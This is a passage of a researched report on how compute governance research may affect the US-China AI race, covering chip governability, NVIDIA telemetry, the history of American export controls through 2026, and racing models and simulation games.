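# Strategic side effects of compute governance research on the AI race

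## What compute governance research is, and what would count as a side effect

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power, or knowledge about it, to monitor, allocate or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Universities, think tanks and AI companies all do research on compute governance. Much of it is on practical questions, such as how a regulator could find out who holds large numbers of chips, whether a chip could report on its own use, and what a limit on the size of training runs would achieve.

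Compute governance research covers supply chains, record-keeping and chip security rather than how AI systems learn, so it seems unlikely to make AI more capable and may be purely protective. But research can also change how governments and companies compete. Officials who learn that AI depends on scarce chips may come to see control of those chips as the goal of a national-security race. States may use chip-level controls for purposes their designers did not intend, and a limit on compute may slow progress for a while and then be followed by a sudden surge. The research could also ease competition, since rivals who can check each other's chips may be able to agree to slow down.

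### Why chips are governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its nineteen authors include staff of the AI developer OpenAI and of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and developers paid for it because larger training runs reliably produced better systems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and they give four reasons.

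Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which were among the leading AI chips of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. But an owner could put a data centre underground, and a satellite picture does not show what is running inside.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

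An inspector can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but has no similar way to measure a research team's talent.

Finally, few firms make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The American firm NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the controlled chips, those for data-centre AI, made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules could target them without affecting ordinary computing.

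These facts describe an industry at a particular time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the concentration of chipmaking offers a narrowing window for governance, while the controls a treaty would most need could take up to four years to develop and four more to spread. Better algorithms also weaken the case for compute governance, because each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute governance could become ineffective if algorithmic progress continues at its current pace, and that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow that progress. Sastry and colleagues give a partial answer, which is that the most capable systems will keep needing more compute for as long as scaling improves performance, so they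 will stay in the hands of a few developers whom a regulator can reach.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into three groups. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI and with what resources. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so a government could require them to report very large jobs. It could also require chip makers and resellers to record every AI chip transfer in an international registry, which auditors would check for diversion.

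Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government might subsidise access for universities or for defensive uses of AI, or buy up most new AI chips at market price and release them at a pace it judged safe. Several governments might pool their chips in a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre. Allocation can speed AI up as easily as slow it down, and Sastry and colleagues think that state support for chip factories has probably sped it up already. The label "purely protective" therefore cannot describe all of compute governance, and at most describes some or all of the research on it.

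Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. As examples, the authors describe chips that communicate at full speed only within a small authorised group, which prevents anyone from joining them into a large training cluster, and chips that slow down or stop when a digital licence expires. In another design, a very large training run could start only after several parties had signed for it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The authors call such technical enforcement highly speculative. They prescribe no specific policy and say that they disagree widely about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

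The paper is frank about harm. Monitoring could expose private computing. Information that companies hand to a regulator could leak to competitors or foreign spies. Restrictions could cost economic growth, and central control over compute could entrench powerful firms or governments. The authors add practical weaknesses: dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and the incentive for anyone cut off from chips to smuggle them or build a separate supply chain. They propose five safeguards:

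- leave small-scale and non-AI computing out of scope
- use privacy-preserving methods
- reserve compute controls for risks that justify prevention in advance
- review the controlled technologies and thresholds often
- write substantive and procedural limits into every control, in statute where possible.

The paper has no separate heading for effects on the race between states and mentions them only in passing. According to the paper, leaks could worsen racing, and denying chips to whole countries could raise geopolitical tension. Openness about how each side uses its compute should usually calm a race, but the paper acknowledges, citing earlier modelling work, that such openness could intensify one in certain cases. The paper's safeguards mostly protect citizens and companies from regulators, and have much less to do with how one state reacts to another.

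### Direct spillover, tested on two hard cases

Research has a direct technical spillover when a result itself helps someone build more capable AI. It has a strategic side effect when it helps change how states or companies compete without adding to AI capability. The claim under test is that compute governance research is purely protective, meaning that neither effect is large enough to matter.

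Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of a large spillover. Safety researchers helped develop this technique, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, and it also made models more useful and therefore easier to sell. Compute governance has no obvious counterpart, but two lines of work are similar enough to need checking.

One is chip telemetry and attestation. Telemetry is a stream of readings of a chip's power draw, temperature and workload. Attestation is cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. NVIDIA offers both in a service called Fleet Intelligence, which is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips. A small program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. For attestation, which works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program collects measurements signed by certificates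 on the device, and NVIDIA's servers compare them with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. A treaty inspector would want something very similar. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, adds that the software can indicate which country a chip is in.

The service probably does help developers a little. NVIDIA promotes it as a way to find idle processors and move work onto them, which lets a fleet do more computing. That gain is much harder to trace to governance research. NVIDIA built the service from its own diagnostic tools, its confidential-computing products and its experience of running hundreds of thousands of GPUs. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, the company stresses that the service contains no hardware tracking, kill switch or backdoor. Ansari describes governance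 methods across the field as likewise borrowing from industry. The most readily available monitoring uses records that cloud companies keep for billing and fraud detection, and one proposal for metering computation would adapt counters that chip designers included for debugging.

Functions designed specifically for governance look more like a burden on the developer. Ansari reports one design for licence-checking circuits that would take up to 1% of an H100's area, and another that would route all of a chip's traffic through a guard processor, slowing it by an amount nobody has measured yet. Location verification may owe more to governance concerns, since the obvious reason to want it is to detect smuggling, but knowing where a chip is doesn't improve a model.

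Published hardware trends are the harder case. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, tracks chips, data centres and training runs from public evidence. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of five leading developers' computing capacity, built from power disclosures, financial filings and analysis of large data centres. Its *AI scaling* reports that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anyone deciding whether to finance a power station or a chip factory could use such figures, as could a laboratory planning its next cluster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the top laboratories may soon take a much larger share of the world's compute, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the industry can make chips.

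Some of the users pay the institute for its work. Its annual review, Epoch AI (2026), lists consultations for the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates. Google DeepMind commissioned a report that extrapolated compute, power and data to 2030 and concluded that the likely bottlenecks could be overcome. OpenAI and xAI were also clients, but for a mathematics benchmark and a model evaluation rather than compute research. The review also quotes staff at GovAI and at two Washington think tanks who rely on Epoch's data for policy work.

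A forecast that the bottlenecks can be overcome can encourage spending, but this is a weak kind of spillover because the forecast includes no method for building anything. Large developers also know their own chips and construction plans far better than outsiders who reconstruct them from filings, so public figures are most useful to those without inside knowledge, such as investors, smaller firms and governments. The scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, probably did much more to justify giant training runs, and they came mainly from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. It is also debatable whether Epoch's work counts as compute governance research, since its stated mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading.

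So the two cases together are consistent with little direct spillover, but not with none. Epoch's data also lets each developer see roughly how much compute its rivals have. That is a strategic effect, and it seems more likely to cause problems.

### Research, advocacy and policy

Discussions of side effects often conflate the research, the advocacy that draws on it, and the policy a government adopts. Researchers establish what is possible or what would follow from a measure. Advocates urge someone to act. Officials adopt policies for their own reasons, often in a form no researcher proposed.

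These categories are not always easy to separate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out about 400 research questions, including how viable compute governance is. It also argues for an international halt and calls on the US national-security community to prepare for one. Barnett and Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that advanced AI may well cause human extinction. Yet some of the paper's questions are about how the United States could secure and measure a lead over other countries, in a scenario the authors consider unacceptably dangerous. An official could pursue those questions and ignore the warning about the scenario.

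Dates help distinguish the categories. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025). Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, so it cannot have caused either measure, though earlier research might have.

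### The test for a side effect

A strategic side effect has to meet three conditions. The first is that the research made a causal contribution, meaning that someone with the power to act used a finding or an idea from it and acted differently as a result. Bringing a decision forward, say by a year, also counts, in proportion to the time gained. Blame is a separate question, because authors can contribute to a policy they opposed.

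A side effect must also involve a change in racing or in how abruptly AI progress arrives. Racing here means giving up safety or caution to reach a capability before a rival. A country that doubles its data centres without cutting any safety work is not racing by this definition. The distinction has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. If governments behave at all similarly, which is a large assumption, research could worsen racing just by changing who is behind, or who believes they are. Abruptness needs separate treatment because a limit on compute could lead to a sudden jump in capability later without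 making anyone less cautious.

The remaining condition is that the outcome differs from what would have happened without the research. Governments had reasons to care about chips before this field existed. The United States, China and Russia have run supercomputing programmes for decades, and the American and European subsidies for chipmaking, about $50 billion each, address concerns about industry and supply as well as AI.

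Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap" as a warning. Mistaken estimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Suppose a published estimate overstated China's AI compute in the same way. This would meet the conditions for a side effect if American decision-makers relied on the figure, developers then dropped safety tests to stay ahead, and intelligence agencies would not have supplied a similar figure themselves. The same conditions apply to benefits. Research that makes a slowdown verifiable should be credited with a benefit only if governments use it, racing eases, and those governments would not have found another way to check on each other.

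## How far the research led to American chip export controls

The most serious charge against compute governance research is that it helped bring about the American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. If so, people who wanted to make AI safer gave one leading AI power a reason and a method for holding back the other. Paul Triolo, who writes on Chinese technology policy, makes this charge in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review.

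Triolo traces the controls to two sources. The first is compute governance, which he defines as the claim that restricting hardware is a way to control AI development. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out counting chips and keeping records of them. The second is the doctrine of choke points, which holds that a country can hold back a rival by cutting it off from a few indispensable suppliers.

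According to Triolo, AI safety circles in 2021 and 2022 worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then narrowed their focus to China. They came to see it as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI, or might gain a strategic advantage by being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Washington then tried to speed up American companies and slow down Chinese ones, and the export controls of October 2022 were its first big step towards slowing China down. Triolo also says the controls made the race more dangerous, but whether that is true doesn't depend on whether he is right about their origins.

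### Ideas, people and money

Triolo starts with early papers, crediting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with indirectly seeding the idea in his work on openness in AI development. He also cites a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, for treating compute as a key factor. The link to Bostrom is weak. In a passage that Triolo quotes in a note, Bostrom judged that a company or small group was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. The passage doesn't contradict the case for chip controls, because it isn't about states, but it gives that case little support.

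The "AI triad" is a more plausible influence on the controls. Ben Buchanan, who later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, used the term in a 2020 paper for the three inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) summarises him as arguing that data was overrated as a choke point, and that compute gave the United States an unusually durable advantage because few places make advanced chips and a government can control their export. This reasoning is close to the logic of the controls, which came two years after his paper.

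Gupta and Reddie call the argument influential, but they infer this from how well it suited agencies that can inspect and license chips, and they cite no record of officials acting on it. The argument also doesn't fit neatly into Triolo's story, because Buchanan was writing about American advantage from the start, so his case for controlling compute didn't need to narrow from general misuse to China.

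Triolo's evidence about people and money centres on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, where Buchanan wrote his paper. Triolo describes CSET as an early promoter of the idea that choke points could slow China's AI. One of CSET's major donors is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds AI safety research. Triolo also says that several former CSET officials working in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the controls and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

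If that is right, people with the power to act did use the research. But Triolo cites no documents and doesn't name the officials. Buchanan's career fits the claim, but his move into government is better evidence of access than of influence. The administration may have hired people from CSET because it already shared their views, and the same people could have argued for chip controls on purely military grounds. The funding is even weaker evidence, because a donor's interest in AI safety doesn't show which argument persuaded an official.

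How far compute governance research led to the export controls depends largely on whether it includes CSET's work. A broad definition would include a study of how to restrict China's AI by withholding chips, even if its author cares only about the military balance. Counting only work motivated by AI safety would exclude most of the evidence of influence. Triolo's two sources overlap at CSET, so it is hard to divide the credit or blame between them.

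He also describes how the AI company Anthropic has pressed for strict export controls. The statements he cites date from late 2024 and 2025, too late to have affected the original rule, and they are advocacy rather than research.

### The reasons officials gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave its reasons in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous systems, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. It wrote that China was also using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights.

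In this explanation, BIS cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to American interests. But it discussed AI alongside supercomputers throughout. In its statement of reasons, BIS didn't mention AI accidents, loss of human control over AI, or terrorists misusing AI, the worries most typical of AI safety research.

BIS had to justify the rule in terms of national security and foreign policy, so its stated reasons may not have been its real ones. Triolo thinks the military case was weak. He argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military links, and that American officials largely misunderstood "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that AI safety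 research persuaded officials, since a wish to stay ahead of China would explain a weak military case just as well.

The rule's technical details do not settle how far the research led to it either. The rule covered chips based on their processing power and the speed of the connections between them. Fast connections let an owner join thousands of chips into one machine, which could train a large AI model or simulate a nuclear explosion.

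Sullivan's public remarks point mostly towards rivalry. In July 2021, he already listed protecting America's "technological ecosystem" as part of the administration's strategy (White House, 2021). Three weeks before the rule, he named computing as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade (Sullivan, 2022). He said advances in computing hardware, algorithmic design and large datasets were leading to new scientific discoveries, economic growth and military modernisation. These are the three parts of Buchanan's triad, which may have influenced him, but they are also a common way to describe AI.

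Sullivan gave a fuller account of his thinking in 2025 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. As national security adviser he had consulted the heads of the leading AI laboratories, technologists who were sceptical of AI, investors and academics, and demonstrations of AI systems early in his tenure had made an impression on him. He sorted the issues into security, economics, society and existential questions. He took the existential questions seriously but found them "too imponderable" for now and concentrated on the other three. His security worries included terrorists using AI for cyber or biological attacks and a rival gaining military advantage. He was describing his general outlook almost three years after the rule, not how he decided on it, but his account suggests that arguments about AI catastrophe were not his main motivation.

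### Whether the controls would have come anyway

The rival explanation is that the United States was already heading for chip controls, through steps that required no theory about how developers train AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces how American policy turned against China over several years. The first Trump administration's 2017 security strategy treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. The defence law for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The pandemic then exposed how fragile supply chains were, and in August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to support chipmaking at home.

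The US was already restricting computing exports for military reasons three years before the *Malicious Use* report. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. According to its 2022 rule, BIS added four Chinese organisations in February 2015 because it believed their supercomputers were being used in nuclear explosive activities. It added five more in June 2019 over very powerful supercomputers and military ties, and seven in April 2021 over support for China's military and weapons programmes.

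BIS also had a practical reason to go beyond lists of named buyers. It wrote that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods were meant for forbidden uses. If an exporter can't tell a civilian customer from a military one, restricting the product for the whole country is an obvious step. American firms dominated chip design and American allies made the key chipmaking machines, which gave officials leverage they could recognize with little help from AI researchers.

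This case is strong and probably accounts for most of what happened, but it explains the timing and scope less well. BIS issued the rule in October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field thought that large AI training runs mattered to the balance of power. The rule covered data-centre chips for a whole country rather than for a longer list of military laboratories. Researchers' argument that AI progress depended on compute could help explain why officials acted so early and so broadly. After ChatGPT, the link between chips and AI was plain to anyone following the news, so similar controls would probably have arrived within a year or two without the research. Internal government records could overturn this judgement about what would have happened.

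### From the first rule to the 2026 defence bill

Later changes offer another way to gauge researchers' influence, because the controls tightened and loosened several times:

- October 2022: BIS required licences to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, and presumed that it would refuse most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the test based on connection speed and adopted one based on performance density, meaning processing power relative to a chip's size. To catch goods sent by indirect routes, it extended licensing to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security still gave the purpose as denying China chips "critical for military advantage".
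- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Close allies had almost free access to chips, China and other arms-embargoed countries had none, and dozens in between faced national caps on total processing power.
- April to July 2025: the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and then let them resume. In May it announced that it would withdraw the Diffusion Framework.
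- December 2025: the administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In return the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.
- November 2026: BIS issued a rule on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

The November 2026 rule closed a gap that Chinese developers had used for years. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give covered companies more than a set amount of computing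 power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Owners can't avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked data centres, and chips already installed come under the rule if their use changes. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must also ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,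 Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally repeals the Diffusion Framework, which the government had never enforced. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to the state newspaper Global Times.

Congress may tighten the controls. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. One is the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Drafts circulated in November would have made the ban permanent. The act would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced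 chips.

The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools, then apply controls to foreign toolmakers such as ASML. An earlier version would have banned these firms from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened it to require permission instead. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final defence bill and neither chamber had passed it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

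### What the reversals show

The H20 and H200 decisions suggest that researchers do not firmly control this policy. Security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration wrote to the commerce secretary to oppose the H20 sales. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person, and Phenomenal World credits him with changing Trump's mind. With White House backing, NVIDIA also led the lobbying that kept a bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips out of the previous year's defence package.

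Controls tightened again in late 2026 because of a scandal. Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), American intelligence officials suspected that she was a Chinese asset, and this fuelled a push in both parties for stricter controls. Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. BIS announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

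These events show that researchers couldn't keep a control in place once a company the president listened to opposed it. They show less about 2022, when a different administration was in office and may have listened to different people. Researchers may also have had more influence over how controls were designed than over whether they survived.

The Diffusion Framework, which would have rationed whole countries' computing power, came closer than any other American rule to the allocation ideas in the research literature. Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, was among the experts who explained it on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, but that does not show that he helped write it. Other guests said the rule was meant to keep American leadership and stop Chinese firms from using chips in places such as Malaysia. The government never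 put the framework into effect.

The November 2026 rule also partly resembles an earlier research proposal that cloud companies should report very large computing jobs. The researchers wanted to identify anyone training powerful AI, while the licence requirement depends on where the customer's owners are based. This looks like the narrowing that Triolo describes, but it could equally have come from officials closing a loophole in rules they already had, and BIS itself called the measure "a logical extension of existing controls".

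### From a research bottleneck to a measure of weapons risk

Gupta and Reddie object that policymakers went from believing that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier AI research to believing that the compute used to train a system shows how dangerous it is as a weapon. They call the second belief the "LLM Mirage", after large language models. The scaling laws made the first belief plausible. Compute became a stand-in for the harm that officials wanted to prevent because it is easy to count and license, unlike intentions and military uses.

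Their clearest example is President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It cited the risk that AI would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it determined which models were covered by their size and training compute. Some weapons need very little of either. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a system to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Training such a system would not require frontier compute either.

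Gupta and Reddie connect the reversals to the government's lack of a precise definition of the weapons risk. Without one, the government had no fixed test to meet before relaxing a control. When the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Framework, it cited burdens on industry and diplomatic damage but didn't address whether the dangers had changed. Gupta and Reddie propose that the government test what systems can do on dangerous tasks and adjust chip thresholds to the results.

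The objection fits the 2023 order and the Diffusion Framework better than the original 2022 rule. BIS had worried about the use of supercomputers for weapons since 2015, so it didn't slide into that concern from a theory about AI research. The small battlefield models also don't show that compute is a poor guide to every danger. A system that could help design a new pathogen might well need large-scale training, and Gupta and Reddie don't claim that compute is irrelevant. The research is only partly to blame for the slide, because the 2024 paper had warned that dangerous specialised models may need little compute, and officials used the part of the argument that was easiest to enforce.

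### How much responsibility to assign

The evidence suggests that compute governance research was at most modestly responsible for the October 2022 controls. Buchanan made his argument before the controls were adopted, and the policy resembled it. He went on to work in the government that adopted them, and Triolo says several of his CSET colleagues did too. It is therefore plausible that the research contributed, most likely by making the controls come earlier or cover AI chips in general. But no public document or testimony yet shows that an official changed course because of the research, and the military reasons for acting were older and probably sufficient. If CSET's work counts as national-security studies rather than compute governance, then compute governance research had very little responsibility for the controls.

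Researchers may bear more responsibility for the design of the Diffusion Framework, but the government never enforced it. They bear almost no responsibility for the H20 and H200 decisions, and the NVIDIA scandal did far more than their publications to prompt the push for new controls in late 2026.

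## Whether national-security framing makes rivals race harder

Even if compute governance researchers did little to bring about the export controls, they may have made the race more dangerous by the way they talk about chips. Leaders who hear that AI depends on a scarce resource, and that a rival country wants it too, may become more afraid of losing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

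1. Researchers present chips as a strategic asset.
2. This raises the stakes that American and Chinese leaders see in AI, and their hostility towards each other.
3. Rivals who are more hostile to each other spend less on safety.
4. So a disaster caused by AI becomes more likely.

A simple mathematical model predicts the link between hostility and safety, so this link is the easiest part to make precise. The evidence on what researchers said and how leaders reacted is messier.

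### How hostility can reduce safety

The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

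Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which gives it a chance of almost s − Δ of a safe win worth 1. The follower has no reason to overtake if

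s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/e, capped at 1. Above that level, the follower would gain by lowering its own safety, and the leader would have to lower its safety in response.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can keep safety at 0.5. If enmity doubles to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, safety returns to 0.5. A policy that makes rivals more hostile could therefore do no harm overall if it also lengthened the lead enough, though these figures don't show whether withholding chips would lengthen it. Enmity also makes no difference while it is smaller than the lead, because the leader can then be completely safe.

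Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this calculation only the follower's enmity matters, because the leader only has to make overtaking unattractive to the follower. If the United States is ahead, American hostility towards China does no direct harm in the model. The danger comes from how much Chinese leaders would mind losing and how much American leaders think Chinese leaders would mind. An American developer with a lead of 0.2 that believed China's enmity was 0.8 when it was 0.4 would cut its safety to 0.25 when it could have kept it at 0.5.

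Higher stakes can raise or lower enmity, which measures how bad a rival's win would be as a share of the gap between winning safely and a disaster. Enmity rises if officials come to believe that the winner will dominate the world, because they then think worse of a rival's win. But it falls if they come to believe that a disaster would be much worse than they had thought, because the gap widens. For example, a follower that values its own win at 1, its rival's win at 0.2 and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 0.8. If it now values a disaster at −1, the gap doubles and its enmity falls to 0.4. Warnings about AI disasters therefore counteract warnings about China, even when the same person gives both.

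The model also implies that openness about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, because a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. This matters for research on counting chips. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the formulas in the paper give a 33% risk, and if each knows both, the risk is 42%.

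Openness between the teams can reduce the risk when they are less hostile. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities fall between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. So publishing a rival's computing power could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how hostile the two sides already are.

### What the model leaves out

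Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Real teams have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities and safety, some are more hostile than others, and a race unfolds over time. The model also fixes each team's capability at the start, so a team short of chips can't respond by building factories. It has no regulators or treaties, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that joint projects and trust between nations could reduce enmity.

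Another simplification is that safety always reduces a team's lead by the same amount. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the idea behind it. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more security than hasty development takes away.

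Abiri thinks well-designed rules often help innovation. He says companies report smoother development under clear rules, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. If he is right, the race model exaggerates the danger. Halving the lead that safety uses up has the same effect as doubling the lead, so in the example with an enmity of 0.8, it would raise safety from 0.25 back to 0.5.

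Environmental rules are a loose comparison, though, and the burden surely depends on the rule. Reporting a large training run takes some paperwork, but holding back a finished model for months of tests could use up the whole lead.

That lead may be small. Abiri cites figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a public chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. This is good advice, but governments may not take it. In the race model, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

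### What players do in simulated races

The model assumes that each team calculates its own advantage. People might be more careful than that, but the evidence from simulated races is not encouraging. In the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, people who had fallen behind leaned towards unsafe development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer exercise, a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, which three of the paper's authors ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

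The players form teams that represent governments and technology companies, mainly American and Chinese. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its AI research, and it can keep its choices secret. A team that deploys the most advanced AI must roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

Players who represented companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team ever delayed over imminent safety concerns. In at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance doesn't explain these choices.

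Players also fought over chips. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded to seize TSMC's chip factories. Losing access to Taiwanese chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the teams trust each other less. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

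These games are weak evidence about the effect of framing. Every group played a race, so there was no comparison group that heard AI described differently. The rules also rewarded teams for gaining power. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players improvised, and then interpreted the results. They completed the standard written report for only 17 of the 43 games. Still, the results count against the hope that people who understand the risks will voluntarily slow down once they are in a race.

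### Who described chips as something to win

Some influential compute research presents chips as a strategic asset, but it is misleading to describe the whole field that way. In 2020, Buchanan treated chips as an American advantage over China. Sastry and colleagues treated them mainly as something a regulator can count, and Barnett and Scher asked whether compute governance would work at all.

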